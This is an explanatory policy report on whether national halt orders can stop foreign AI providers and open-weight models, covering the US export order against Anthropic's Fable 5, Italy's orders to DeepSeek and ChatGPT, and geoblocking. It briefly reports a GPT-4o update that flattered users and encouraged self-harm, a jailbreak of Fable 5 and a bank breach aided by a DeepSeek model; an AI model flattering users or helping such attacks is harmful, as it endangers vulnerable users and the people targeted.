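# How far national halt orders reach foreign AI providers and open-weight models

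## What a halt order has to reach

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop offering, distributing or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system, temporarily or permanently. Governments have issued such orders to protect personal data and on grounds of national security, and some laws provide for them in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, national authorities can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk AI system if its provider doesn't correct formal faults such as missing technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page. For general-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products, the Commission can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its *Article 93* page.

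"Withdraw" and "recall" are terms from product safety law. The maker of a faulty heater can stop shipping it and ask buyers to return theirs, and customs officers can hold new ones at the port. AI systems are distributed differently. People access some through one company's servers and others through files that many people already have. An order's effect depends on how people access the system and whether anyone involved is within the government's reach.

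### Hosted services and open-weight models

Most people use AI as a hosted service, which runs on servers its operator controls. Users reach it through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Every request goes to the operator's servers, so the operator can refuse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what a hosting developer can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A government that can compel the operator therefore needs little else to halt the service. Anthropic, a US developer, disabled two of its models worldwide after a US order in June 2026 (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight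 Models*, 2026).

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are available for anyone to download. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, so none of the levers listed above works on that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. According to the paper, a developer that stops distributing such a model makes it harder to get, but no reliable method prevents people from using and sharing the copies they have.

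Developers of open-weight models accept this description. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. It calls open release one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The framework has no recall procedure for a model that proves unacceptably dangerous after release, and leaves the response to hosting platforms and other downstream companies. Even a repair reaches only the users who choose to install it.

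People can also turn copies of a model into derivatives, which are models made from its weights by further training, compression or merging with other models. In a joint November 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products where its origin is never disclosed. An order that names a model has to specify whether it covers derivatives, and someone has to recognise them.

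Tse and colleagues point out that serving or retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which leaves that work to well-resourced organisations. These organisations are easier to find than individuals with laptops, but they can release smaller or altered versions that ordinary users can run.

Many models exist in both forms. DeepSeek, the Chinese company at the centre of most attempts so far, runs a chatbot on its own servers and publishes weights that other companies run on theirs. An order that shuts down the chatbot does not remove the weights from those companies' servers.

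### The path from developer to user

An intermediary is any company between provider and user that a government can order to act. Two kinds are specific to AI. A model hub, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, stores model weights on its site and lets people download them. An inference host runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them.

| Point on the path | What it supplies | What a government can order there |
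|---|---|---|
| Provider | The hosted service, the published weights, or both | Shut the service, stop publishing, or refuse users who appear to be in the country (geoblocking) |
| Model hub | Storage and downloads of weights | Delete the files or refuse downloads |
| Inference host | Access to a copy on the host's servers | Stop serving the model |
| Internet provider | The connection between user and service | Refuse to carry the traffic (network blocking) |
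| App store | Installation and updates of the app | Remove the app from the country's store |
| Payment firm | Transfer of subscription and API fees | Refuse payments to the provider |
| User's device or company server | The machine that runs the app or the model | Stop using the system, delete the copy |

No single use depends on all seven. Someone who chats with DeepSeek's app needs the app store once, to install it, and an internet provider and DeepSeek's servers every time. Only paying users need the payment firm. A business that buys access to a DeepSeek model from an inference host sends nothing to DeepSeek. A business with its own copy needed a model hub once, to download it, and has needed no outside party since. It can run the model offline in a closed data centre, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* noted in July 2026, and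 regulators then have little means of knowing which model is running there.

There are many inference hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. Of the 29 hosting companies it listed in the last quarter of 2025, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. The sample covers one service's listings, not a country's whole market, but it gives an idea of how many companies an order might have to address besides DeepSeek itself. Older models also stayed in use after their successors came out, so an order against only the newest version would miss part of the traffic.

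The end user may not know which model is answering. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have built Chinese open-weight models into their operations for customer assistance, coding and stock-taking. A ban on "using" such a model would have to bind the company that installed it, since a travel site's customer has no way to comply. The House Homeland Security Committee found much of this commercial use hard to track.

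### Claiming jurisdiction and enforcing it

Governments can write laws for conduct anywhere. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* calls a national law extraterritorial if it regulates what people do outside the borders of the state that made it. The EU AI Act is extraterritorial in this sense because *Article 2* covers providers that place AI systems on the Union market, including those established in third countries. International law tolerates much of this regulation where the conduct has substantial effects in the regulating state.

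Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to make an order effective by force, and in general it ends at the border. Police officers, bailiffs and inspectors may not act on another state's territory without its permission. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith drew out what this means for the internet in an article that answered those who thought national law could not work there at all. Tobago could pass a law that purports to bind the whole world, Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, wrote, but the effective scope of the law would depend on Tobago's ability to enforce it. He found three groups against whom a state can generally do so:

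- people and companies with a presence or assets in its territory;
- those against whom it can obtain a judgment that a foreign court will enforce;
- those whom another state will extradite.

The second and third groups are small in practice. Courts have no general duty to enforce another country's judgments, and they often refuse when a judgment conflicts with their own country's regulatory policy. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries, and publishing model weights is unlikely to be a crime in the country that encouraged it.

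The remaining way to enforce a halt order is through the provider's presence or assets in the country. In 2000 a French judge ordered the US company Yahoo to keep French internet users away from Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo argued that it could not do so without removing the items for everyone, but it had property in France that the court could seize. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) lists that threat among the reasons Yahoo gave way. In this report, an offshore provider is a company that offers an AI system in a country where it has no office, staff or assets that the country could seize. The country therefore cannot threaten to seize its property, as France could with Yahoo's. DeepSeek claimed to be in roughly this position in January 2025, when it said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the Italian Data Protection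 Authority's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

Only a foreign provider's home state, the country whose courts and police can compel it directly, can reliably force it to stop. Any other government has to get that state's help, persuade the provider to comply voluntarily, or act on what is inside its own borders.

Goldsmith thought the last of these could achieve a great deal. Through what he called indirect regulation, a state can penalise local users, put duties on local internet providers, regulate the hardware and software through which material arrives, and regulate the financial firms that handle payment. This succeeds if it makes the activity burdensome enough to reduce it to a level the state can accept, even if some people continue. In a later piece in the *Yale Law Journal*, Goldsmith wrote that states usually have effective authority over data infrastructure in their territory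 and over the firms that use it. That authority covers an inference host with servers in the country, even when the model on those servers came from abroad.

Goldsmith's 1998 argument concerned material that had to keep crossing the border, such as web pages, broadcasts and bets placed with foreign casinos. A hosted AI service is similar, because every question and answer crosses the border and gives a local intermediary another chance to refuse. Model weights need to cross only once. After that, measures aimed at internet providers and payment firms have no traffic to act on, and only the local users and local machines remain from his list. The state has full legal power over both but has difficulty finding them.

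### Measuring what is left

Legal reach and practical effect are different quantities, and a simple measure helps to keep them apart. Residual use is the share of earlier use of a system that continues in the country after a halt order. Divide the earlier use by route: the official app, the website, domestic inference hosts, copies on local machines. For each route r, let

- s be the share of all earlier use that the route carried;
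- b be the fraction of the route's use that the order actually binds, meaning that it stops there at least at first;
- m be the fraction of the people stopped who find another way to the same model.

The order interrupts s × b of all use on that route. Of this, a fraction m comes back by some other way, so the lasting loss is s × b × (1 − m). Subtracting the loss from each route's share and adding up the routes gives

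**Residual use = Σ s × (1 − b × (1 − m)), summed over all routes r.**

Use that moves to another route is still counted under the route it left, so it isn't counted twice. The formula also assumes that the people stopped were average users of the route. If the heaviest users are the ones who find another route, m should be weighted by usage.

In an invented example, the app accounts for 50% of a country's use of a foreign model, the website for 20%, domestic inference hosts for 20% and local copies for 10%. The government orders only that the app be removed from app stores. Suppose that this binds just 30% of app use (b = 0.3), because phones that already have the app keep it, and that half of the people stopped go to the website or elsewhere (m = 0.5). Former app users then still account for 0.5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 42.5% of all earlier use. The other routes keep their 50%, so residual use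 is 92.5%.

With the same figures, doubling b to 0.6 lowers residual use to 85%, as does cutting m to zero with b unchanged. But an order against one route can't reduce use below the share that other routes already carry. Even if it stopped every use of the app and nobody switched to another route, 50% of use would remain, because that share never went through the app.

Counting requests and counting users can give quite different values of the shares, s, because a company that puts a model behind its customer service desk may send more requests in a day than thousands of people with the app. The values of b and m are harder to find. They have to come from evidence about actual orders, and they change. For example, m for the app is high while the website is open, falls if the government blocks both together, and may rise over the months as people learn the alternatives.

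There is some reason to expect a high m for software developers. When Li and colleagues simulated sending requests for one DeepSeek model to whichever host suited each request, average throughput (the speed at which text comes back) was about 90% higher than through DeepSeek's official service. Li and colleagues work for the company that does the routing. Hosts also differ in reliability and in how much text they accept, so switching takes testing. Still, a developer who loses access to the official service may be only slightly worse off.

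Residual use measures whether people stopped using a system, not whether the order prevented harm. If the concern is personal data flowing to a foreign company, a user who moves from that company's app to a domestic host has solved the problem, but the formula counts the move as a failure. If the concern is misuse, the formula can overstate the order's success. People who want a model for an attack have the strongest reason to find another route, and use could fall by half without affecting them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. In September and October 2026, an intruder breached several of South Korea's largest banks with the help of a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. An attacker who did this from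 abroad would not count toward South Korea's residual use, and a South Korean order to stop using the model would not bind them.

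## Orders addressed to the provider

The most direct kind of halt order requires the provider to stop, and two governments tried this. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek, which has no office outside China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, a domestic company based in San Francisco.

### The US order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it to get round its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan,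 2026).

Officials first tried persuasion. They talked with Anthropic for hours on the morning of Friday 12 June and failed to get the model withdrawn, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The rest of the day went as follows, in US Eastern time:

- **1:00 pm:** Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down.
- **5:21 pm:** A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives. The time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
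- **9:26 pm:** Amazon's cloud service posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the text.
- **About 10:00 pm:** Users lose access to Fable 5.

The models were still running when the 90-minute deadline passed. Anthropic shut them down less than five hours after the letter arrived. Some weeks earlier, it had complied with an informal government request to cut off one foreign telecommunications company, but it withdrew a whole model only after receiving a binding order. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

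The letter legally imposed a licence requirement. US export rules let the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. This one required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

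Those terms did not bar Anthropic from serving US citizens. But US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The requirement therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A service can use an internet address to estimate which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

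The halt was nearly complete. Anthropic had not published the weights, so cloud companies offered the models under arrangements with Anthropic and could withdraw them at its request. In the residual-use formula, b (the fraction of use the order binds) was near one on every route, and m (the fraction of people who find another way to the same model) was near zero. Users could still switch to other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover.

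The Commerce Department's power to do this is doubtful. Its letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence where an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also notes that the department had concluded, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the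 department already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access could amount to a slow release of the technology, because someone who sends a model enough questions can train a rival on the answers, a process known as distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the definition of a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

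These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic carried out the order while publicly disagreeing with it. The company had filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion, and defying the order to test it would have put the business and its executives at risk of prosecution. An order from a provider's home state can thus take effect well before any court has decided whether the state has the power to issue it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had needed no review by other departments and that AI companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

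The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department ended the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and both models became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power.

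How much the shutdown improved security is unclear. In Anthropic's tests, eight other models reproduced the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Seven were American models that stayed on the market throughout. The eighth, Kimi K2.7, came from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the government could not have had it withdrawn by sending a letter to an American company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the researchers had found.

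Foreign users lost access to the models without any decision by their own governments. Anthropic had approved organisations in many countries to use Mythos to repair their software, and the US order interrupted that work, including in allied countries. A country that depends on a foreign provider's hosted service can lose it through a halt order from the provider's home state as well as from its own government.

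### Italy's order to DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chat website had been open to users in Italy since November 2023, and its app came out worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. According to the order that followed, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to them.

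On 30 January, the Garante found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as usual. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, and the Garante concluded that DeepSeek plainly did so. It found breaches of seven articles, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, and ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

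Like the American letter, this order did not explicitly tell the provider to switch off its service, but obeying it meant refusing users in Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer them without processing what they type. Anthropic stopped more than its order required because it could not separate the users it had to exclude from the rest, while DeepSeek stopped less than its order required. The only visible withdrawal was that of the app, which came before the order, in response to a request for information. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The Garante had no legal power to make internet providers cut the connection, and Longo thought the word "blocks" in its announcement about DeepSeek looked optimistic in hindsight.

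A year later, the order was still in force and DeepSeek was still sending users' data directly to servers in China, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. The company had made smaller changes. In February 2025 it added a section to its privacy policy telling European users that it might process and store their data on servers in China. It later let them opt out of having their conversations used for training. In late May, under pressure from the Greek data protection authority, it appointed the Vienna firm Prighter as its EU representative.

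A second Italian regulator got further with a more modest demand. The competition authority, AGCM, opened a consumer protection case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be invented. DeepSeek did not reply to the notice, and AGCM published it in its official bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and proposed remedies. These remedies, set out in AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025), included permanent warnings in Italian, terms of use in Italian and workshops to teach its staff Italian consumer law. In December AGCM made the promises binding, with fines of up to €10 million for breaking them, and described the Italian terms as the first national customisation of DeepSeek's site (AGCM, 2025). The warnings were in place by the end of April 2026 (AGCM, 2026).

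One Italian authority holds DeepSeek to a promise to communicate with Italians in Italian, even though another has forbidden it to process their data. DeepSeek promised to show the Italian terms to every user with an Italian internet address, and it could use the same address check to block those users.

### Why an offshore provider complies

DeepSeek met one Italian demand and ignored most of the other within the same year. Its lack of an Italian office can't explain the difference, since it had none in either case. The two authorities asked for different things, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. Let

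- V be what the country's market is worth to the provider;
- C be the cost of the changes the regulator wants;
- F be the penalty for refusing;
- p be the chance that the state can actually impose that penalty;
- q be the chance that the state can close the market anyway, for instance by blocking the service.

If the regulator demands changes and lets the service continue, a provider that looks only at its own costs complies when

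**C < pF + qV.**

A warning banner costs very little, so even a small risk on the right-hand side is enough. A halt order asks for the market itself. The provider complies when V < pF + qV, which is the same as

**(1 − q)V < pF.**

If the state cannot collect anything (p = 0) and cannot be sure of closing the market (q below one), this condition fails for any market of value. The provider loses nothing more by staying until it is shut out. Market access is therefore good leverage for obtaining changes but poor leverage for obtaining a permanent exit. A temporary halt falls between the two, because the regulator can offer to restore access in return for improvements. The calculation leaves out reputation and the wish to avoid a dispute, which may well have mattered to DeepSeek.

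Assets and staff in the country raise p because the state can freeze an account, seize equipment or prosecute a manager. Large American technology companies have European offices and a great deal of European business, and Longo observes that they tend to comply with European privacy rules, though slowly. Revenue makes the market worth keeping and gives the state local customers whose payments it can intercept. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free and told AGCM that it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy, so there was little consumer revenue to intercept.

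A provider's wish to stay in a market also depends on how many users it has elsewhere, and DeepSeek has enough to do without Italy. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. It also cites Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's share of use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia.

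Christakis and Raj compare Europe with South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads and returned after making changes. They attribute the difference to enforcement leverage, accountability structures and market incentives. The South Korean regulator had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, which made its threats more believable. Christakis and Raj also allow that a young company facing a dozen regulators at once may simply have dealt with some before others. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. But South Korea offered DeepSeek a way back within weeks, which the calculation above suggests would have helped whatever the regulator's reputation.

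A local representative makes an order easier to deliver but does little to help enforce it. European digital laws increasingly require foreign companies to appoint one, as Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. AGCM's first notice to DeepSeek got no answer, and an address in Vienna solves that problem. But a representative is usually a small specialist firm that holds none of the provider's money and has no control over its servers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes the view in its guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope that a representative is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records. The provider in Hangzhou still has to pay any fine for ignoring an order.

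### The EU AI Act's version

The EU AI Act uses the same mechanism for general-purpose models. Under Article 54, a provider established outside the EU must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative in the EU before placing such a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This warns the Commission but also removes the only contact inside the EU.

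The duty does not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, its architecture and information on its use are public. DeepSeek has released models under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive open-source licences. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Below that threshold, the Act requires no local contact for these open models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Lawmakers included the exemption to spare universities and small developers who give their work away. A representative could not have retrieved downloaded copies anyway.

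Article 93 contains the halt power, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission may also request that the provider comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has identified. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that does not carry out a requested measure faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

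The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. An Article 93 request in late 2026 would therefore work best against a recent model from a company with business in Europe.

Against an offshore provider, the Act raises F but does little to raise p. It improves on Italy's position in one respect, because a single request from the Commission covers the whole EU market, which is worth far more to a provider than Italy alone. If the Commission wants changes, the larger market gives the provider more reason to comply. If the Commission wants the model withdrawn permanently, the provider also loses more by obeying, and the outcome depends on whether the Commission can collect the fine or get others to close the market.

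### Fines that foreign companies have not paid

Clearview AI, a US company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. DeepSeek later told the Garante much the same. Clearview did not pay the fines, nor did it pay a further penalty of €5.2 million that the French authority imposed in 2023 for disregarding its order.

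In the formula's terms, p was close to zero and Clearview had no European market to lose. The Dutch authority then said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. Doing so could raise p, because a director may some day travel to Europe even if the company never opens an office there. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers on similar reasoning.

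Clearview behaved differently in the United States, where it settled a lawsuit in an Illinois court in 2022 by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide. The Illinois law it was accused of breaking protects much the same interest as the European rules, people's control over their biometric data. Unlike in the European cases, the court could enforce a judgment against Clearview because it is an American company.

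In a British case involving much less money, the communications regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, plus £100 a day, for not answering requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. The company had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the British demands violated its right to free speech under the US Constitution. The site could afford £20,000, so its refusal was about jurisdiction.

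Foreign courts give regulators little help in collecting fines. Many US states have adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. A provider's home government may also discourage it from complying voluntarily. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned large American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or free expression to satisfy European or British rules might break US law. An American provider might therefore be penalised at home for obeying a foreign order.

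Neither company provides an AI chatbot, and both had unusually little to lose in Europe. A provider with paying European business customers would be more exposed. Still, fines in the tens of millions were no more effective in these cases than one of £20,000, which shows that the size of a fine matters little once it cannot be collected.

### Persuading the home state

A government that can't get a provider to comply can ask for help from one that can. So far, most cooperation over DeepSeek has been among governments that can't get it to comply either. Thirteen European countries opened inquiries. In early 2025 the Lithuanian regulator, VDAI, announced in *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app* that the European Data Protection Board would discuss the company on 11 February. The Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover enforcement against AI companies generally.

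Regulators had a practical need to coordinate. If a foreign company has a main office in the EU, the regulator of that country leads the case for the whole Union. DeepSeek had none, so each national authority had to act for its own territory, and Italy's order protected only people in Italy. Coordination lets regulators share evidence and present one set of demands, and it puts more of the company's market at stake. This may help explain why DeepSeek appointed a representative for the entire EU after Greek pressure. However, none of the participating regulators can send an inspector to DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou.

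Only China can do that, and it has no evident reason to enforce European privacy law against one of its most successful AI companies. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also hinders direct cooperation, because it forbids organisations to hand data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that wanted to show its records to a European investigator might need Beijing's permission first.

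Washington acted within two days of Amazon's warning because it believed its own security was at risk. Allied governments and companies had been asking for more access to Mythos, but this did not prevent the shutdown. The American order suggests that a foreign government is more likely to obtain a halt by showing the home state a danger that both share, such as attacks on banks, than by complaining of a breach of its own rules.

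According to press reports, Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Such a restriction would treat leading models as strategic assets, as the US order of June 2026 did. It could close DeepSeek's hosted service to users abroad, which the Garante has failed to do in Italy, and stop the weights of future models from being published. But it would follow Chinese priorities and could end abruptly. European regulators would have no say in which models it covered, and companies abroad would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

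## Geoblocking by the provider

Two years before its order to DeepSeek, the Garante halted ChatGPT in Italy, and that time the provider complied. The Garante announced the halt on 31 March 2023, on the ground that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the system. The halt began the next day, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns. The halt was temporary and OpenAI had a way to resume service, which by the calculation above makes a foreign provider more likely to comply.

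OpenAI complied with the Italian halt order by geoblocking users who appeared to be in Italy. A willing provider can set up a geoblock within hours, but it still has to work out where its users are.

### How a provider locates its users

Every request to a hosted service carries an internet protocol (IP) address, which the service uses to return its answer. Internet companies hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases list the country where each block is in use. The service looks up the address and refuses the request if it comes from a blocked country. This check takes little computation, so the service can repeat it at every request. However, it finds the place where the traffic last emerged, which may not be where the user is. A user can get around the check with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. An ordinary office network can have the same effect if, for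 example, an employee in Milan connects through the company's servers in Frankfurt.

Providers therefore add other checks. Early ChatGPT users needed both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*).

| Check | When it usually happens | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Every request | Where the connection appears to start | Traffic relayed through another country |
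| Phone number | Sign-up | The country that issued the number | Foreign numbers, and accounts opened before the order |
| Payment card | Subscription or purchase of credit | The country of the bank that issued the card | Free users, foreign cards and purchases through a reseller |
| Company details | Opening of a business account | Where the customer is registered | Foreign subsidiaries, and the customer's own customers |
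| Account behaviour | Continuously | Signs of sharing or resale, such as one account active in many places | Small-scale use that looks normal |

A halt order usually comes when a service already has users in the country. People in Italy who had ChatGPT accounts in March 2023 had passed the phone check with Italian numbers, so unless OpenAI went back through its account records, only the IP check kept them out. In a country OpenAI had never served, such as China, new users also had to get past the sign-up checks.

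A stricter provider can refuse any account that shows a single sign of the blocked country, such as an Italian phone number. This catches more people who disguise their connection but also shuts out Italians living in Paris.

Adding checks helps less when people can buy accounts that have already passed them, because a buyer gets past every check by paying the seller. If three checks each independently stopped 70% of the people trying to get round them, only about 3% would pass all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but the checks are not independent when such accounts are for sale.

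A geoblock also covers only the service the provider applies it to. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) point out in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant GitHub developed with OpenAI, kept working in Italy throughout the ban.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT allowed economists to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the block was still in force. It followed 8,193 users of GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing software code, of whom 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. It subtracted the change in Austria and France after the block from the change in Italy over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that affected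 all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

The preferred measure was releases, which are versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release on a given day was normally about 2.4%. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, on the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly in either group.

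Google searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day, on a 0-to-100 index of relative search interest, and the increase faded over the next three days. The index does not measure how many people searched. The number of people in Italy using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's IP address, rose by roughly a tenth that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had spent the two days finding a way round the block. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the search and Tor figures cover all internet users in Italy and cannot be linked to the developers in the sample.

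Their 2024 paper superseded the first. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly, but developers closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). Less experienced users produced more than before, possibly because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes. They were about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day for the first two working days. The main results do not report releases separately, so the 50% fall in releases comes only from the earlier, smaller study.

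A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a loss of productivity. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 8.7% in the first week of the block and by an average of 6.4% over its four weeks. The quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently lost 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

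The two teams therefore disagree about beginners. They also define them differently, as Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined in 2017 or later as less experienced, about half the sample. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user was active on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each user did in a week. The time spans may matter too, because a beginner could work faster for four days without ChatGPT and still fall behind over a month.

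Bonabi and colleagues recognised that VPNs could make the measured effect too small, because the study would still count Italians who regained access as blocked. They therefore checked the first week separately, assuming that few people would have adopted a VPN by then. The earlier search data cast doubt on this assumption, because interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day.

If VPNs had gradually undone the block, the loss should have shrunk from week to week. Compared with the last week before the block, the loss was 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second and 0.7% in the third, but it rose to 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first-week figure is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the results neither confirm nor rule out gradual evasion.

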